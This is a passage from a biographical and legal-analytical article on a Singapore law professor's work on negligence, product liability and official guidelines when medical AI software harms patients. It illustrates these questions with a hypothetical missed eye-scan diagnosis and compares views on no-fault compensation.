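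Amirthalingam, Chan and Lim gave several reasons for this. Developers often refuse to reveal their code, even the people who build a machine-learning system may struggle to explain what it did, and the training data may be flawed in ways an injured pedestrian cannot discover. Nanyang Technological University summarised their view as "Traditional negligence law simply won't work here." They suggested that regulators might have to make manufacturers strictly liable or create new rules on product liability.

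That may be too pessimistic about negligence. The three mentioned an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. A court can deal with such carelessness under the ordinary rules. The case for strict liability is stronger when the software itself fails and nobody can find out why. Even then, many product liability laws require the victim to prove that the product was defective, which for opaque software could be almost as hard as proving negligence.

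The three also expected platform businesses and other technology companies to face more claims as their products became part of daily life. They advised that, besides meeting technical safety standards, these companies would have to protect privacy and data security and be open about how their algorithms work.

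## Medical AI, negligence and his present role, 2019–2026

Chan's main work on AI is about who should pay when medical software harms a patient. He spoke on the subject at an SMU conference in December 2019, and that talk probably grew into *Medical AI, standard of care in negligence and tort law* (Chan, 2021), his chapter in the book he edited with Man Yip. The chapter discussed the liability of doctors and hospitals in Singapore and Malaysia. Chan accepted that AI could sometimes outperform doctors at diagnosis but would still make mistakes, and he concluded that the ordinary tort of negligence was flexible enough to deal with them.

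Chan thought judges could balance efficiency, medical innovation, the profession's ethical guidelines and the patient's welfare when applying the standard of care. For example, a judge could be more lenient towards a hospital that tested a new tool carefully than towards one that bought it to save money and never checked whether it worked.

He also argued that neither vicarious liability nor non-delegable duties in themselves justify making hospitals strictly liable. Software is not an employee and cannot commit a tort, so the hospital is not vicariously liable if the doctor used the software with reasonable care.

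Non-delegable duties extend liability to the work of outside contractors, but they also depend on somebody's carelessness. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a brain injury during a swimming lesson that a contractor ran for her school. The UK Supreme Court included the contractor's negligence among the conditions for such a duty. So a hospital might have to pay if it sent scans to an outside company and a technician there carelessly misread them, but not if the company's software made an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

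Lawyers in Britain have since reached similar conclusions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, issued one on harm from AI in July 2026. Clyde & Co concluded in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that the usual test for medical negligence still applies, and that the trusts that run public hospitals will owe a non-delegable duty when they use AI.

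### The tests for medical negligence

The usual test comes from two English cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had neither restrained him nor given him a relaxant drug. Doctors at the time disagreed about taking these precautions. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), about a child who died after a doctor failed to intubate him, the House of Lords added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Judges therefore leave most medical questions to doctors but can reject a common practice that makes no sense. Singapore's Court of Appeal adopted this Bolam–Bolitho test in 2002.

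The same court changed the rule for medical advice in *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* (2017). A scan suggested Hii had tumours in his pancreas, and he agreed to surgery. Laboratory tests afterwards showed he had none. He sued over the diagnosis and the advice, and lost on both. The judges kept the Bolam–Bolitho test for diagnosis and treatment, but thought advice should depend more on what patients need to know. Under their test, a patient first had to show that the missing information would have mattered to a reasonable person in his position, or that the doctor should have known it would matter to him. The court then asked whether the doctor had the information and, if so, whether there was a good reason to withhold it, such as an emergency.

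Parliament replaced that test with section 37 of the Civil Law Act, in force since July 2022. A doctor's advice now meets the standard if a respectable body of medical opinion accepts it as reasonable practice. That opinion must be logical and must require doctors to tell patients what someone in their circumstances would reasonably need to make an informed decision, along with anything the doctor should know is important to the particular patient. The statute is a compromise between *Bolam* and *Hii Chii Kok*. In a 2023 article in *The Tort Law Review*, Chan examined how it applies to patients with mental health conditions.

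### A doctor, an eye scan and a wrong answer

Suppose a woman with diabetes has her eyes photographed at a clinic, and software checks the images for signs of disease. Singapore has a tool of this kind, the Singapore Eye Lesion Analyser Plus (SELENA+). The software finds nothing, and the doctor sends her home. But she has early damage to one retina and later loses the sight in that eye.

The doctor plainly owed her a duty of care, so the dispute would be about breach. In *Untangling the legal web* (2023), an interview for the university magazine SMU City Perspectives, Chan said it was unclear whether a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI recommendation is negligent. He thought a court would probably need to know the doctor's reasons. If the hospital had tested the software on similar patients, the photograph was sharp and the woman had no symptoms, many doctors would probably have relied on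 the result. If she had complained of dark spots in her vision, it is hard to see a logical reason for sending her home without another look.

The doctor could also make the opposite mistake by dismissing the software's correct warning about the photograph as a false alarm, and the woman could lose her sight. False alarms are common when a disease is rare. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, gives the example of a breast cancer test for a group of women, 1 per cent of whom have the disease. The test detects 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 891, so a woman with a positive result has about a 9 per cent chance of having cancer.

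A doctor who dismisses a flag may therefore be right about the odds and still be negligent. Seeing a specialist might take the woman an afternoon, but she could lose an eye if the diagnosis is missed. English judges have already reasoned this way. In *Marriott v West Midlands*, which Berz cites, the risk to the patient was small, but the possible harm was so serious that there was no logical defence for failing to refer him. Eye disease is also far more common among people with diabetes than cancer is in Berz's example, so the doctor would have even less excuse.

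As long as medical opinion is divided, *Bolam* may protect both doctors who rely on the software and those who do not. But Chan said in 2023 that medical AI was too new for anyone to predict confidently what other doctors would consider acceptable.

The woman must also prove causation by showing that a careful doctor would probably have found the disease in time to save her sight. She need not explain why the software got it wrong, because her complaint is about what the doctor did with its answer. Opaque software is a bigger obstacle if she sues the developer, since she would then have to find the fault in the program or in how the company built it. It could also be an obstacle if she claims the hospital should never have bought the software, but records of its past errors might be enough to prove that claim.

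The patient might also complain that nobody told her a computer had checked her eyes. In the SMU City Perspectives interview, Chan said that the law would probably not require a doctor to understand or explain the details of an AI model, and he warned against "information dumping". He thought it important that the doctor knew how reliable the tool was for the intended use. He advised patients to ask whether doctors had used the tool for similar conditions, how safe it had proved and, if it was new or experimental, what the alternatives were.

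This does not settle whether a doctor must volunteer that AI is involved. Berz suggests a useful distinction, though for English law. A doctor may have to warn patients in a particular group if the tool is known to work less well for them, but if nobody has tested it on that group, the uncertainty alone may not be enough to require a warning. The second point seems too generous to hospitals, because a patient might well want to know that nobody had tested the software on people like her, and a hospital should not benefit from failing to find out how well it works for them.

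Chan's practical advice was mostly for hospitals. He said they should study a tool before adopting it, question its developers, train staff where possible, and keep checking its performance. A hospital that did all this could still have to pay if a doctor it employed used the tool carelessly.

No Singapore court appears to have decided a negligence claim over medical AI. The country's best-known judgment on automated software, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), concerned cryptocurrency trades at mistaken prices and was mainly about contract law.

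### What official guidelines can add

Chan turned to official guidelines because there were no decided cases and little settled medical opinion. He presented this work at a bioethics conference in Porto in October 2023 and published it online in August 2025. In *AI in healthcare*, Chan (2026) considered how each element of negligence, from duty of care to defences, should apply to doctors and hospitals that use AI, and particularly whether guidelines could inform the standard of care. He argued that the guidelines prompt a closer look at how judges apply the existing rules to three problems: doctors' reliance on AI, what patients should be told about its use and risks, and systems whose results nobody can explain.

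His main example in the 2023 interview was Singapore's Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines (AIHGle). According to the OECD, the Ministry of Health, the Health Sciences Authority (which regulates medical devices) and the state's health technology agency wrote them to protect patients and increase trust in medical AI. The 2021 version was for developers and "implementers", which covered hospitals, clinics and laboratories. In slides for an international meeting, the Health Sciences Authority (2022) highlighted two of its recommendations for implementers: to supervise how AI is adopted and used, and to have a plan for taking a system out of service.

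These guidelines are not legally binding, as Chan pointed out, but a judge could still use them as evidence of what a reasonable hospital does. English courts already treat clinical guidelines this way. Berz notes that a doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the health service, usually has strong evidence of reasonable practice. A doctor who departs from it will have to explain why. If staff at the eye clinic had noticed for months that the software was missing cases, but the hospital had no plan for switching it off, the woman's lawyer could point to the guidelines and ask why it had no plan.

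The AIHGle guidelines would help less with the doctor's decision about her scan, because a recommendation to supervise the use of AI does not settle whether a doctor should trust a particular result. Government agencies wrote the guidelines, so a judge applying *Bolam* would still want to hear what practising doctors think.

The ministry published version 2.0 on 10 March 2026. Singapore General Hospital's *AI in healthcare a game changer for Singapore* explains that the first version came out before hospitals had widely adopted generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, whose uses range from summarising records to suggesting a diagnosis. The new version addresses developers, deployers and users separately, whereas Chan's article had treated doctors and hospitals together as AI implementers. Typically, the hospital would presumably be the deployer and the doctor the user.

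This fits a distinction Chan was already making in 2023, when he advised hospitals to check tools and train staff but warned that one employee's careless use could still make them liable. The new division could help a court decide whose mistake it was. If the hospital never told its doctors that the eye software performed poorly on blurred photographs, the hospital is the obvious defendant. If it did tell them and a doctor ignored the warning, the doctor is personally at fault and the hospital is vicariously liable as the employer. The division could also let each of the three organisations blame another, which would not help a patient who cannot find out what happened inside any of them.

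Version 2.0 does not change the rules for approving medical devices. The Health Sciences Authority confirmed in a briefing that developers need not show compliance with AIHGle when they apply for approval (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore HSA provides medical device regulatory updates*, 2026). A hospital therefore cannot assume that an approved product meets the guidelines, which makes Chan's advice to question developers before buying, if anything, more important. Courts judge conduct by the standards of its time, so a claim over a scan from 2024 would depend on the 2021 version.

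### No-fault compensation and the demand for reasons

Chan's approach leaves some patients without compensation. If the hospital chose the eye software carefully and the doctor used it sensibly, the woman has no claim against either, however badly the software failed. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021), Holm, Stanton and Bartlett treated such problems as another reason to stop relying on negligence and pay injured patients from a fund.

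Holm and colleagues described a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who asks an AI system about a patient with chest pain. She has been told it is more accurate than the average heart specialist. It gives a 76 per cent chance of one condition, so she treats the patient for that. He actually has a different condition, for which the treatment is dangerous. On ordinary principles she is negligent if a specialist would have made the right decision. Holm and colleagues thought this unfair, because her department had directed her to trust the system and given her little time to think. They also cited research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, which training and better design can reduce but not reliably remove.

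A court could partly answer this by holding the hospital responsible for the conditions in which she worked. But the patient would first have to work out whether to sue over the doctor, the hospital's system or the software, and then prove the case. In New Zealand, which has had a no-fault scheme since 1974, he would apply to a public body without having to prove that anyone was to blame, but he could not also sue for damages.

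The scheme covers injuries that are not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment, taking the patient's existing health into account, so the woman with diabetes might still have to argue about whether the clinic's mistake or her disease caused her to lose the eye. Holm and colleagues conceded that such schemes tend to cost more, and that critics think they weaken the incentive to be careful.

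Their article appeared seven months before Chan's chapter, so it is not a reply to him. His argument about vicarious liability and non-delegable duties does not address theirs either, because he was discussing what existing tort law allows, while they wanted legislators to replace part of it. In the 2023 interview he reported a common worry that liability without fault would deter hospitals from using AI. That is a reason not to make hospitals strictly liable, but it is a much weaker objection to a public fund, because an individual hospital would not have to pay for each injury.

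Berz stays within negligence but sets stricter conditions for when a doctor must use or follow AI. Regulators must have approved the system, a body such as NICE must have endorsed it, and doctors must know enough about its purpose, data and limits to judge whether it suits their patients. Outperforming doctors on average is not enough without these conditions. Once they are met, a doctor who declines to use the system should have a better reason than unease. A doctor can have a duty to follow a particular result only if the system also provides a medical explanation for it, for instance by highlighting the part of the retina that led to the warning.

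Chan put more weight on reliability and less on explanation. Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, which supports his view. Berz replies that drugs must pass trials with clear standards, and that the checks on medical AI are weaker. This seems mainly an argument for better trials. Berz also admits that explanations can overwhelm doctors as well as help them. Explanations matter more when a patient is unusual, because the doctor needs to know whether the system has accounted for what makes the patient different.

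Berz cites Chan's 2021 chapter to support the point that once doctors generally accept an AI tool for some purpose, following it may be evidence of good practice and departing from it will need a justification. Berz adds that most areas of medicine are far from that stage. Like Tamir, Berz cites Chan under the name "Yew".

Chan later suggested, with Amirthalingam and Lim, that manufacturers might have to face strict liability. This can be consistent with the 2021 chapter, which was about doctors and hospitals. A doctor can re-examine the patient or ask a colleague, and a court can judge whether the doctor did so with care. A manufacturer's mistakes are harder for outsiders to find. Under strict liability, the woman who lost her sight might be able to recover damages from the developer even though her doctor had done nothing wrong.

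### Present role

Chan did much of this work while serving as SMU's Vice Provost for faculty matters, a post he held from July 2022 to June 2025, according to his university CV. He is now Professor of Law. He held the Lee Kong Chian Professorship in 2022–23 and gave its public lecture on whether the modern law of vicarious liability is coherent. A 2025 article applied the same doctrine to the government.

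His work on health law extends beyond AI. He published *Health Law and Medical Ethics in Singapore* in 2021 and has since written about police powers over people with mental illness. He has sat on the Ministry of Health's advisory committee on restricted research since October 2023, and joined an expert committee reviewing the Human Biomedical Research Act in November 2025. He has been a civilian member of the Military Court of Appeal since 2020.

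On 24 July 2026 he gave the opening address and a talk on product liability at a Singapore Academy of Law seminar about technology and the future of personal injury law. His CV lists AI in legal education among his recent projects but does not yet list a publication on it.
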